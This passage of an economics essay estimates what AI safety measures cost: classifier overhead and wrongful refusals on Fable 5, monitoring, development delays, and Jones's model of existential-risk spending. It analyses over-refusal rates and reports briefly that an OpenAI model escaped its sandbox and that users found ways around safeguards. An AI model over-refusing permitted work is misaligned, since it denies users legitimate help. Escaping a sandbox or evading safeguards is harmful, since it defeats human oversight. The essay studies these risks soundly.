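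Anthropic then tightened some safeguards and loosened others. At the end of June it added a classifier that blocked a newly reported way around them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but doesn't give a rate. In August, after the company retrained its biology classifier, the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions with Fable 5.1 in September.

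Most of these refusals seem to come from the classifiers rather than the model's training. In tests for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, while the classifiers on Fable 5.1, which has the same weights, still blocked some harmless uses. This distinction helps in estimating how much usefulness safeguards take away, because a company can loosen a classifier in weeks without retraining the model.

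Users can't always tell when a safeguard has affected an answer. Fable 5 at first had a hidden safeguard against its use in developing advanced AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologized, made the safeguard visible, and warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. Someone who gets a worse answer without notice has no refusal to complain about, so counting complaints will underestimate how much a hidden safeguard reduces usefulness.

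### Monitoring and staff

Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. The storage costs very little. A company that answers 200 billion requests a year, of the average length that Sharma and colleagues found, would hold about 1.3 petabytes of text at any time. At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing it would cost about $300,000 a year.

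People cost more. Anthropic has announced a team to watch around the clock for reports of serious new attacks. Keeping one post filled at all hours takes about five employees, or $5 million a year at $1 million each. Anthropic also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams, an opportunity cost that would hardly appear in the payroll. Outside testers are cheap by comparison. Sharma and colleagues paid $95,000 in rewards for an estimated 4,720 hours of attempts to break their prototype, or about $20 an hour.

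The largest cost of monitoring may be the loss of customers who won't accept it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs well-known reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept its secret questions for 30 days. A bank or hospital could object for similar reasons. In September Anthropic offered businesses new privacy protections it described as equivalent to keeping no data, which suggests the objections were costing it sales.

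### Turning the figures into money

If a company spends $10 billion a year on computing for customers before adding safeguards, a 20% overhead costs $2 billion a year and a 1% overhead costs $100 million. Anthropic would spend about $10 billion a year on this computing at its 2026 rate if 40% of its computing still served customers.

Estimating the cost of refusals requires two more assumptions. The first is that the average request uses 5 cents of computing, which means the company answers 200 billion requests a year. Five cents is plausible because a request of the average length above would sell for about 22 cents at Fable 5's prices, and Anthropic's revenue is roughly four times what it would be spending on computing for customers. The second is that a wrongly refused request costs the user either 10 cents or $10. At $40 an hour, 10 cents pays for about ten seconds of an office worker's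 time, enough to reword a question, and $10 pays for 15 minutes.

| | 20% overhead, 0.38% wrongly refused | 1% overhead, 0.05% wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | $2 billion | $100 million |
| Requests wrongly refused | 760 million | 100 million |
| Cost of refusals at 10 cents each | $76 million | $10 million |
| Cost of refusals at $10 each | $7.6 billion | $1 billion |
| Total | $2.1 billion to $9.6 billion | $110 million to $1.1 billion |

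If each refusal costs 10 cents, computing makes up over 90% of the total cost of either system, and the company should work on cheaper classifiers. If each refusal costs $10, refusals make up most of the total, and more accurate classifiers would justify a good deal of extra computing. Cunningham and colleagues could measure everything in the right-hand column except the value of a refused request, and the total changes tenfold depending on that value.

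An average value may also be badly wrong, because the refused requests are not typical. Fable 5's classifiers most often blocked requests about biology and medicine, which Anthropic itself considers the greatest opportunity for AI to do good. If answering one refused request in a million would have saved a drug developer a month's work worth $1 million, those rare cases alone would add $1 to the average cost of a refusal, even if most of the other requests came from students who found the answer elsewhere.

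The prices of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do not show how much value the safeguards take away, because Anthropic launched both at the same price and sells Mythos 5 only to vetted customers. If anyone could buy the model with or without safeguards, the extra that people paid for the unguarded version would measure what the safeguards take away from them. Anthropic also bills users for some requests that it blocks before the model has answered. These payments are transfers to Anthropic, so they should not count as a further cost to society.

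The cost of computing is also hard to estimate because it depends on whether the company can buy more chips. The $2 billion figure applies only if it can buy 20% more. If it can't, a 20% overhead means its existing chips answer a sixth fewer requests. A company earning $40 billion from those requests could lose up to $6.7 billion in revenue, or up to about $400 million with a 1% overhead. These sums replace the computing costs in the table and should not be added to them. The loss to society would be smaller, since many of the customers turned away would buy from a rival.

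### Why a snapshot misleads

Engineering can quickly reduce the computing that safeguards require. The overhead of Anthropic's classifiers fell from 23.7% to about 1% in a year. A company that had rejected classifiers in January 2025 because of their overhead would have been relying on an outdated figure by January 2026. Part of the reduction had little to do with safety research. Cunningham and colleagues found that updating the larger classifier, without changing how they used it, cut its overhead to a third.

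More capable models, however, can need broader safeguards that trigger more often. The newest classifiers flagged 0.05% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, and six months later the safeguards on Fable 5 were triggering in up to 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so the rate rose less than a hundredfold, but it clearly rose. Anthropic no longer thought it enough to block a narrow set of questions about weapons. It chose the broad safeguards because it would otherwise have had to hold the model back for weeks or months, so some of the usefulness lost to refusals would have been lost to delay instead.

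Safeguards can also drive customers away. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. Leike had predicted this, arguing that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive because business customers can switch models so easily. He gave the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter limits than its rivals and was less widely used, though he cautioned that the products also differed in other ways. Losing customers also distorts the measured refusal rate. If biologists stop using a model that refuses their questions, its refusal rate falls even though the safeguard now costs the company more.

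Some safety training makes the product better, so its tax is negative. InstructGPT was an early example, and *The case for a negative alignment tax* makes the argument more generally. Training that keeps a model like Astra within its permissions would also have a negative tax. A company doesn't need a rule or a cost-benefit analysis to persuade it to adopt such training. But this benefit can't be counted against the cost of Fable 5's biology classifier, because a company can have the better-behaved model without blocking any questions about viruses.

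## What slower development costs

Slower development may well be the largest cost of AI safety work. If AI adds as much to the economy as some forecasters expect, delaying the whole field by a month would cost far more than AI companies now spend on audits, filters and compliance combined.

Delay is also the hardest cost to measure. Engineers can measure the cost of a classifier by switching it off and comparing the results, but they have no such test for a delay because they can't observe what would have happened without it. Rivals may overtake a company that slows down, or they may slow down too, so the delay at one company is a poor guide to the delay to AI as a whole. The value of the lost time also depends on how much AI will add to the economy, and published forecasts of that differ by a factor of fifty or more.

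### What a month is worth

Suppose AI will eventually make the US economy, which produces about $30 trillion a year, permanently *L* percent larger. If everything AI does arrives a month late, the country loses one month of the full increase:

cost of a month's delay = *L*% × $30 trillion ÷ 12

The cost is $25 billion if *L* is 1 and $1.25 trillion if *L* is 50.

A one-month delay costs a month of the full increase, even though the gains will build up over many years. On a graph of AI's extra output over time, the delay shifts the curve one month to the right. The area between the old and new curves is the loss, and it equals the final height times one month, however slowly the curves rise. Discounting reduces the loss modestly. If the gains build up evenly over ten years, a rate of 3% a year lowers the $25 billion to about $22 billion.

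The formula no longer holds if AI permanently raises the economy's growth rate. Suppose growth rises from 2% to 3% a year. A month's delay then leaves the economy about 0.08% smaller in every later year, a loss that starts at $25 billion a year and grows by 3% annually. Together, these losses are worth $625 billion today at a discount rate of 7% and $1.25 trillion at 5%. At 3% they have no finite value, because they grow as fast as discounting shrinks them. Delaying the extra percentage point of growth by a month can cost as much as delaying a one-time gain of 50% by a month.

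Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, published one of the lowest forecasts in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that companies could profitably hand about 4.6% of work to AI within ten years and save about 14% of the cost of that work. Multiplying the two gives a rise in productivity of roughly 0.66%, and extra investment would bring the rise in output to about 1%. In 2025, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, predicted that AI would raise US output by 3.7% by 2075. In 2023, Goldman Sachs predicted that AI would raise world output by 7% over ten years.

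At the high end, Charles Jones has used 10% annual growth to illustrate what AI might do. After a little over five years at that rate, the economy would be 50% larger than it would have been at 2%. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the arguments for 30% annual growth, which would produce the same gain in about 20 months. They found such growth plausible if AI can replace most human labor, but warned against being confident.

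| Forecast or scenario | Rise in output | Cost of a month's delay to the US |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | about 1% | $25 billion |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 3.7% | $93 billion |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% | $175 billion |
| Five years of growth at 10% | 50% | $1.25 trillion |

Acemoglu's inputs came from studies of models from 2023 or earlier, so his figure is probably too low by now. But the sums in the table overstate the cost of delaying new models. People would keep the models they already have, so *L* should include only what the postponed models would add. And if businesses take years to reorganize around each new model, a short delay in its release may hardly change when they finish.

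The benefit and the danger also both depend on how capable the AI is. Acemoglu's 1% is for AI that takes over a small part of ordinary office work, and such AI is unlikely to escape human control. Someone who uses his figure to show that delay costs little, and a 10% chance of extinction to show that delay is worthwhile, is combining estimates for two different technologies. Combining Goldman Sachs's 7% with a negligible danger is at least consistent.

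### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

Anthropic's recent delay shows how hard it is to apply this formula to a real decision. The company's chief executive, Amodei, announced the delay on November 30. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, at least six weeks later than planned. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. According to Ortutay, Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

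Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones, and it describes this wait as an experiment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety work. Customers can still use all of its current models.

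Amodei argued that a six-week delay is substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a six-week delay now holds up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in late 2025.

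The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, estimated a much smaller effect. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's staff can keep improving existing models and looking for better methods during the delay, and the training run that starts in January can use whatever they find.

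The 14-day wait would have a larger effect than a single six-week delay if Anthropic kept it up, because it would apply to every new model, and each model helps to build the next. Lifland expects that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has also proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would postpone the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

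Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same model and found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock point out that these delays are shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hopes to gain by slowing down. Their results agree well with Lifland's, but the agreement is weak support for either, since both come from the same model, which has wide uncertainty.

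### The company's delay, the field's delay and the public's loss

Anthropic's delay is at least six weeks, while the delay to the whole field may be only two or three days. The public's loss depends on the field's delay and the value of AI. The table shows the cost of each delay, calculated with the formula above and taking the field's delay as 2.5 days.

| Permanent rise in output from AI | Loss if the field loses 2.5 days | Loss if the field loses six weeks |
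|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2 billion | $35 billion |
| 7% | $14 billion | $242 billion |
| 50% | $103 billion | $1.7 trillion |

Assuming that the whole field had lost six weeks would overstate the public's loss by a factor of about 17. The lower figures are rough too. Lifland's estimate is for dangerous capabilities, and useful ones may arrive on a different schedule. The table also counts only the United States, which produces about a quarter of the world's output.

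This table doesn't show Anthropic's own loss. If its next model would bring in an extra $500 million a week and goes on sale six weeks late, the company loses $3 billion of revenue. Some customers will buy from a rival in the meantime, so the rest of society loses much less than $3 billion. The staff transfers cost far less, about $12 million for six weeks of 100 people's time at $1 million a year each, although their absence could delay other projects at a greater cost.

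Investors did not seem worried. Ortutay reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. But the shares had been trading for only eleven days, and the essay also proposed laws that would bind Anthropic's rivals. One day's price change isn't enough to isolate the cost of the delay from the effects of other news.

The pause may also have delayed Anthropic by less than six weeks. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic's job logs and earlier plans could settle the question, and the METR staff now working inside the company might be able to see them.

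Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice. Those forced decisions matter when estimating the costs of safety work. If Anthropic could not have trained the model securely in November, the delay resulted from weak security and only partly from a choice to be careful.

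Rivals' responses can make the field's delay shorter or longer than models predict. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. If rivals speed up to win Anthropic's customers, the field may lose no time, and a less careful company may take the lead. But Amodei argues that other companies copy responsible practices once job candidates ask for them. If the other leading companies each delayed a training run by six weeks too, the public would lose more than if Anthropic delayed alone, but it would also get more of whatever safety a delay provides.

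Unlike the pretraining delay, the release pause immediately denies customers the use of finished models, but Anthropic can still use them for its own research. The pause could therefore deprive the public of more benefits than the pretraining delay would, while doing less to postpone dangerous capabilities. It is a sensible response to misuse by customers, which the filters are meant to prevent, but a poor response to the risk that a model might escape from the laboratory.

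These delays are much shorter than what some researchers want. The AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030 and add 50% to the US economy, a ten-year delay would cost $150 trillion before discounting. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, and wants a pause followed by an international agreement. Amodei thinks a full pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

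### Li Gan's model

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a company that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research, and serving customers. Gan measures every cost in lost services to customers, so he doesn't have to put a price on delay. When the company moves computing power to safety research, customers lose services now if it was being used to serve them, or later if it was being used for capability research, because better models arrive late.

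The model covers the period from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Gan assumes this period lasts 18 months at full speed, with 50% of computing power going to capability, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Total computing power doubles every six months.

The speed of progress rises with the square root of the computing power used for capability research. A company that halves this research's share of its computing power therefore works at 71% of full speed. It finishes only 4.1 months late, in month 22.1, because its supply of chips keeps growing.

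The monthly danger of losing control of AI for good depends on the models and on what safety research has learned:

monthly danger = (danger of running the current model + danger of moving to a stronger one) × *e*^(−*S*)

Here *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Raising *S* by 0.69 halves the danger from every later model. If the monthly dangers add up to *H*, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − *e*^(−*H*).

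The value of customers' services rises with the square root of their computing power, multiplied by the quality of the model. Gan's main budget allows customers to lose 11.5% of that value over the 18 months, or about two months' worth of services. Within that limit, customers' share of computing power can fall from 45% to 35.2%, and safety's share can rise from 5% to 14.8%. If the shares are held constant at those new levels, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%.

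Spending the same budget early works better. The best plan that Gan found gives safety more than a third of all computing power at the start and returns that share to 5% halfway through the rise in capability. Under this plan, the chance of catastrophe falls to 51%. Safety knowledge gained early helps protect against nearly all of the later danger, and customers lose little because the first models are weaker and there are fewer chips to divide. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the same plan lowers it to 14%.

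These percentages depend on assumed inputs and are not estimates of what safety spending achieves. Gan assumed the 50/5/45 split and took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The Project also judged that the risk would fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan represented that regime as a 12-month pause at the start, and set the productivity of safety research so that such a pause would cut the risk to 40%. He uses the 25% case to show what happens if the danger is smaller. It is not a separate check on the result, because the plan cuts *H* by about 49% in both cases, which lowers the risk from 75% to 51% in one and from 25% to 14% in the other.

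The assumed 5% for safety also looks high. It amounts to 9% of the company's research computing, while Anthropic measured 6% over a week in July. Gan assumes that half of what the company learns about safety needs no dedicated computing power, because engineers learn it from models already in use. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

In the model, the loss from delay depends on how much customers can use of the computing power freed when capability research ends, which is half of the company's total. If they can use all of it at once, every month of delay keeps it from them, and taking computing power for safety from customers during the 18 months causes a smaller loss than slowing capability research. If they can't use any of it, delay only keeps the better models from them, and slowing capability research causes the smaller loss.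 Slowing research becomes the worse option once customers would have more than about 64% of the company's computing power after the research ends.

| Source of one more unit of computing power for safety | Risk reduction per unit of services lost, if customers can use all the freed computing power | The same, if they can use none of it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Capability research | 0.062 | 0.111 |

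The cheaper choice also depends on how much of its computing power the company already uses for capability research. If the share is above 64%, a small cut hardly slows the research, and slowing it is cheaper in either case. Gan notes that at least 73% of Anthropic's computing expense in the first half of 2026 went on things other than serving paying customers. That points towards slowing capability research, but the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

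Gan's unit of cost makes these comparisons possible without a forecast of economic growth. But the model has no prices, so it can't show whether a lower risk is worth two months of lost services. It also counts only a company's customers, which leaves out, for example, a patient who would have benefited from a drug that a customer never developed.

### How unknown productivity becomes unknown delay

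A government could promise to keep the monthly danger below a fixed ceiling, however long the delay. Nobody can predict how long that would be, because nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the same scenario to show how much this missing measurement matters.

He limits the danger to about 4.9% a month for the whole field, or 1.6% for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would carry 57 times the permitted danger, so research must halve the danger 5.8 times. If all computing power goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and all of them take at least 17 months. If the research is half as productive, it takes at least 34 months.

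Gan then simulates companies that slow down just enough to stay under the ceiling. In the right-hand column below, each month of delay costs $1.25 trillion, since AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything would surely add far more than 1% to the economy.

| Productivity of safety research, compared with the scenario | Delay | Cost if AI raises US output by 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 12 months | $15 trillion |
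| Half | 25 months | $31 trillion |
| A quarter | 52 months | $65 trillion |

The costs are upper limits because they are based on the longest delay at any stage, and some stages may arrive sooner. Even so, a mistake about a quantity nobody has measured could add tens of trillions of dollars to them.

A government may also promise that the delay will not exceed 12 months, because a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up. No policy lets it keep both promises if productivity might be less than 0.57 of the value in the scenario. One policy that works if productivity is at least 0.69 of that value puts all computing power into safety for the first year, then repeats the normal path of development with the larger supply of chips. Under this policy, customers get no services for 30 months. They lose 100% of their services over the first two years but only 13% over five years, so a cost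 of this kind is unclear unless the period is given.

Rules that fix the delay have the opposite problem, because they leave the risk uncertain. In Gan's example, a rule sets minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety and slows development by a year. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world is exposed to each dangerous model for longer.

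### Lives and income lost by waiting

The strongest reason not to wait is that people are dying of diseases AI might help cure. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

National output figures leave out most of the value of longer lives. About 3 million Americans die each year. If AI will eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a month's delay means 25,000 more deaths, which would cost $250 billion at the usual $10 million per death. That is more than the lost output under every forecast above except the highest.

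Jones weighs such gains against extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). (His later work on how much to spend on reducing the risk asks a different question.) He supposes that AI raises economic growth to *g* = 10% a year but carries a yearly chance of extinction of *δ* = 1%, and that people value a year of life at *v* = 6 times what they consume in a year. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, they should stop using AI after

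*T* = 1/*δ* − *v*/*g* = 100 − 60 = 40 years.

By then they would be 55 times richer if they survived, but they would have accepted a 33% chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value somewhat faster as people grow richer, the best time to stop is after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. Economists disagree about which assumption is right.

The same reasoning lowers the estimated cost of delay when the expected gain is large. On the more cautious assumption, a 50% rise in income is worth only as much as a 33% rise would be if every added dollar were worth as much as a dollar is today. A month's delay would then cost about $830 billion instead of $1.25 trillion.

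Medical progress changes Jones's answer because an extra year of life does not lose its value in this way. If AI also halved the death rate, even the cautious people in his model would accept roughly a one in four chance of extinction in exchange for longer lives as well as more money.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 years. Building it would therefore raise their life expectancy if the chance *p* that it kills everyone is below 97%, because (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is then greater than 40.

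This compares building superintelligence now with never building it, which is a much bigger step than delaying it. About 0.75% of people die each year. If the chance of catastrophe is 25%, waiting a year raises the life expectancy of people alive today as long as it lowers that chance by a little more than half a percentage point. In his version with a 25% risk, Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk to 10%. Even if safety research were only a tenth as productive as he assumes, the pause would easily lower the risk enough. So a person can accept Bostrom's view of what is at stake and still favor waiting, if safety research makes some progress in the meantime.

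Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations to see what follows from the ordinary interests of living people. Including future generations makes the case for waiting much stronger, because they would lose everything in an extinction and very little from a year's delay.

Bostrom and Gan also differ about when to pause. Bostrom often favors moving quickly until a very capable system exists, then pausing briefly before full use, because researchers learn most from the system they need to make safe. In Gan's main scenario, pausing earlier helps more, and an ordinary pause in about the last two months raises the risk because the models are already dangerous. If Gan assumes instead that safety research becomes three times as productive and half of the early knowledge becomes useless, the best time for a year-long pause moves from the start to month 9. Both views depend on how well today's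 safety research applies to future models, which is still an open question.

### Irreversible harm and the value of learning

Waiting is most valuable when a decision can't be reversed and more time would show whether it is a mistake. Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study this case in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology makes each industry more productive but might cause a disaster, and an industry that has adopted it may be unable to stop using it. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology gradually, speeding up as time passes without a disaster. If a more powerful technology would do more damage, faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly.

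An example with invented numbers shows why. A technology is worth $1 trillion, but there is a 10% chance that it will do $5 trillion of permanent damage. Using it now has an expected value of $1 trillion − 10% × $5 trillion = $500 billion, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Waiting a year would reduce the benefit by $50 billion. If that year is certain to reveal whether the technology is dangerous, society will use it only in the 90% of cases where it is safe, for an expected value of 90% × $950 billion = $855 billion. Waiting is therefore worth $355 billion more than using the technology now.

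The gain shrinks if researchers might learn nothing during the year. Waiting is still worthwhile if they have more than about a 12% chance of finding the danger when it exists. If they are certain to miss it, society pays $50 billion to run the same risk a year later.

The economist Joshua Gans objects that people often learn about a technology by using it, and that waiting then teaches them little and faster adoption is generally better. His argument and the case for waiting can both be right, about different dangers. OpenAI learned by running an unreleased model that it could escape its sandbox, and companies find many faults in their chatbots only after millions of people have tried them. But nobody should learn by experience whether a superintelligent system would seize control, because if it did, people would have no chance to use the lesson.

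So what a company does during a delay matters more than how long the delay lasts. Six idle weeks at Anthropic would slow development as much as six weeks in which a hundred extra people look for flaws in its training methods and security, but only the second could change what the company does in January. The delay is more valuable because Amodei has promised to extend it if progress is poor, which lets the company act on what it finds. Amodei has not said publicly which finding would be bad enough to stop the training run, so outsiders can't yet estimate how likely the six weeks are to change the decision about whether to go ahead.

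## Putting a value on a lower risk of catastrophe

Economists can value a lower chance of catastrophe much as they value safer roads, by multiplying the number of deaths it would avoid by the value of a statistical life. The result is enormous because a catastrophe could kill everyone. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) calculates that a country facing a 1% risk of extinction from AI should spend 15.8% of its GDP each year for ten years on reducing that risk. For the United States, this would be about $4.9 trillion a year, more than 3,000 times what Anthropic seems to spend on computing power for safety research.

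Jones states all his assumptions, so anyone can redo the calculation with other numbers. The answer depends most on how well safety spending works, which nobody has measured.

### Jones's rule for spending

Jones imagines a country of identical people who divide their income between consumption and safety work. AI arrives whatever they do. After some years it either kills everyone or proves permanently safe, and the more people have spent on safety by then, the smaller the chance that it kills them. They care only about their own lives, so future generations have no weight in the model.

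These people should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more to them than another dollar of consumption. At that point

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here *s* is the share of income spent on safety, and effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption.

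For a rough minimum, Jones assumes an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%. People should then spend at least 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP. Jones supports the effectiveness figure only by calling it plausible, though it seems modest, since raising spending by 1% would lower a 1% risk only to 0.9999%. The minimum is proportional to effectiveness, so an effectiveness of 0.001 would lower it to 0.18% of GDP.

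### The full model

Effectiveness is unlikely to stay constant, because the first billion dollars should buy more safety than the last. In the full model the risk therefore falls along a curve:

risk = *δ*(1 − *φ*) + *δφ*(1 − *ξ*)^*n*

where *n* is total spending, measured in years of GDP. The other symbols are in the table, with the baseline values and the ranges that Jones used in his simulations.

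| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *δ*: risk of extinction without safety work | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| *φ*: share of that risk that spending can remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| *ξ*: share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Time until the danger arrives | 10 years | 5 to 20 years |

Jones notes in slides from August 2025 that, at the baseline, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625%, and no amount of money lowers it below 0.5%. The best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%.

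The best share falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5% or a life is worth $5 million, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. More effective spending can also lower the share. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk, the best share is 12.5%, because less spending is needed to remove most of that risk. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the share to 29.5%.

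Across 10 million simulations, the best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of them and zero in a third. The average depends on the ranges that Jones chose, and nobody knows whether they are right. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

### When spending stops being worthwhile

The best share at the baseline solves this equation, the sixth in Jones's paper:

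*e*^(6.93*s*) = 6.93 × 0.5 × 1% × 122 × (1 − *s*)²

The 6.93 is −10 × ln(1 − 0.5) and expresses the effectiveness of spending over ten years. The 0.5 × 1% is the removable risk. The 122 is the value of life when the danger arrives. By then, a 40-year-old who had 40 years left will have only 30, and Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, so the value is 180 × 30/40 × 0.99^10 ≈ 122. The formula's last term is included because people value each dollar more as they have fewer left to consume.

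At *s* = 15.8%, both sides equal about 3. At *s* = 0, the left side is 1 and the right side is 4.2, so the first dollar of safety is worth $4.20. If the right side were below 1 at that point, even the first dollar would be wasted. Changing one input at a time shows where this happens:

- The risk must exceed 1 / (6.93 × 0.5 × 122) = 0.24%.
- The effectiveness term must exceed 1 / (0.5% × 122) = 1.64. Solving −10 × ln(1 − *ξ*) = 1.64 gives *ξ* = 15%, so a year's GDP must remove more than 15% of the removable risk.

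The equation seems to contain a mistake that makes both thresholds too low. As written, the tests look easy to pass, because many experts put the risk far above 0.24% and a year's GDP is a great deal of money.

### A problem with the units

Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP and lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points. Consumption and GDP start out equal in the model, so at 122 years of consumption per life, this reduction is worth 0.33% × 122 = 0.41 years' GDP. The supposedly best plan therefore costs almost four times what it is worth. Jones himself values removing all of the removable risk at 60% of one year's GDP, well under half of the plan's cost.

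This appears to be because Jones measures spending in units of ten years' GDP but the value of life in single years of consumption. Using the same unit for both divides the 122 by ten.

| | Equation as published | With matching units |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the first dollar spent | $4.20 | $0.42 |
| Risk above which spending pays | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| Share of removable risk that a year's GDP must remove | 15% | 81% |
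| Best yearly spending if the risk is 1% | 15.8% of GDP | nothing |
| Best yearly spending if the risk is 5% | 33% of GDP | 8.3% of GDP |
| Best yearly spending if the risk is 10% | 40% of GDP | 15.8% of GDP |

By a rough calculation, about five in six simulations would also give zero, instead of one in three. If the spending lasts ten years, the 1.8% minimum becomes 0.18%, or about $56 billion, a year.

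The case for large spending survives the correction, but fewer people should accept it. Jones says his result holds even for people who think the risk is only 1%, but with matching units and his other baseline values, it holds only for those who think the risk is at least several percent. The abstract of his published chapter also gives a simpler argument, which the mistake doesn't affect: avoiding a 1% risk is worth $100,000 per person, or about 5% of GDP a year over two decades. That is the most people should pay to remove the whole risk with certainty, and no one is proposing a way to do that.

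### Where the risk figures come from

The source of the risk figure matters a good deal, since at these values a 1% risk justifies no spending and a 5% risk justifies spending 8.3% of GDP. Jones cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Different groups of respondents answered three versions of a question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

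| Cause and period | Median answer | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 5% | 16% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 10% | 19% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so the figure in the second row should not be higher than the figure in the first. The wording evidently changed the answers by a factor of two. The questions also cover disempowerment, which people might survive, and none is about the next ten years, the period in Jones's model. A 5% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.5% per decade, which is too low to justify any spending if Jones's other values are kept the same. If the danger is concentrated in the years when AI first overtakes people, most of the 5% could fall within one decade.

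The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined an invitation from Grace's team to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took the perspective of people who already worry about extinction. About 14% of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited answered, and they may have been more worried than the rest. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust the method is because of misunderstandings. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, lists other known biases in such answers, including probability compression, the tendency to pull very small and very large probabilities towards the middle. Someone who believes a disaster is very unlikely may write 1% when one in 100,000 would be closer to what they think.

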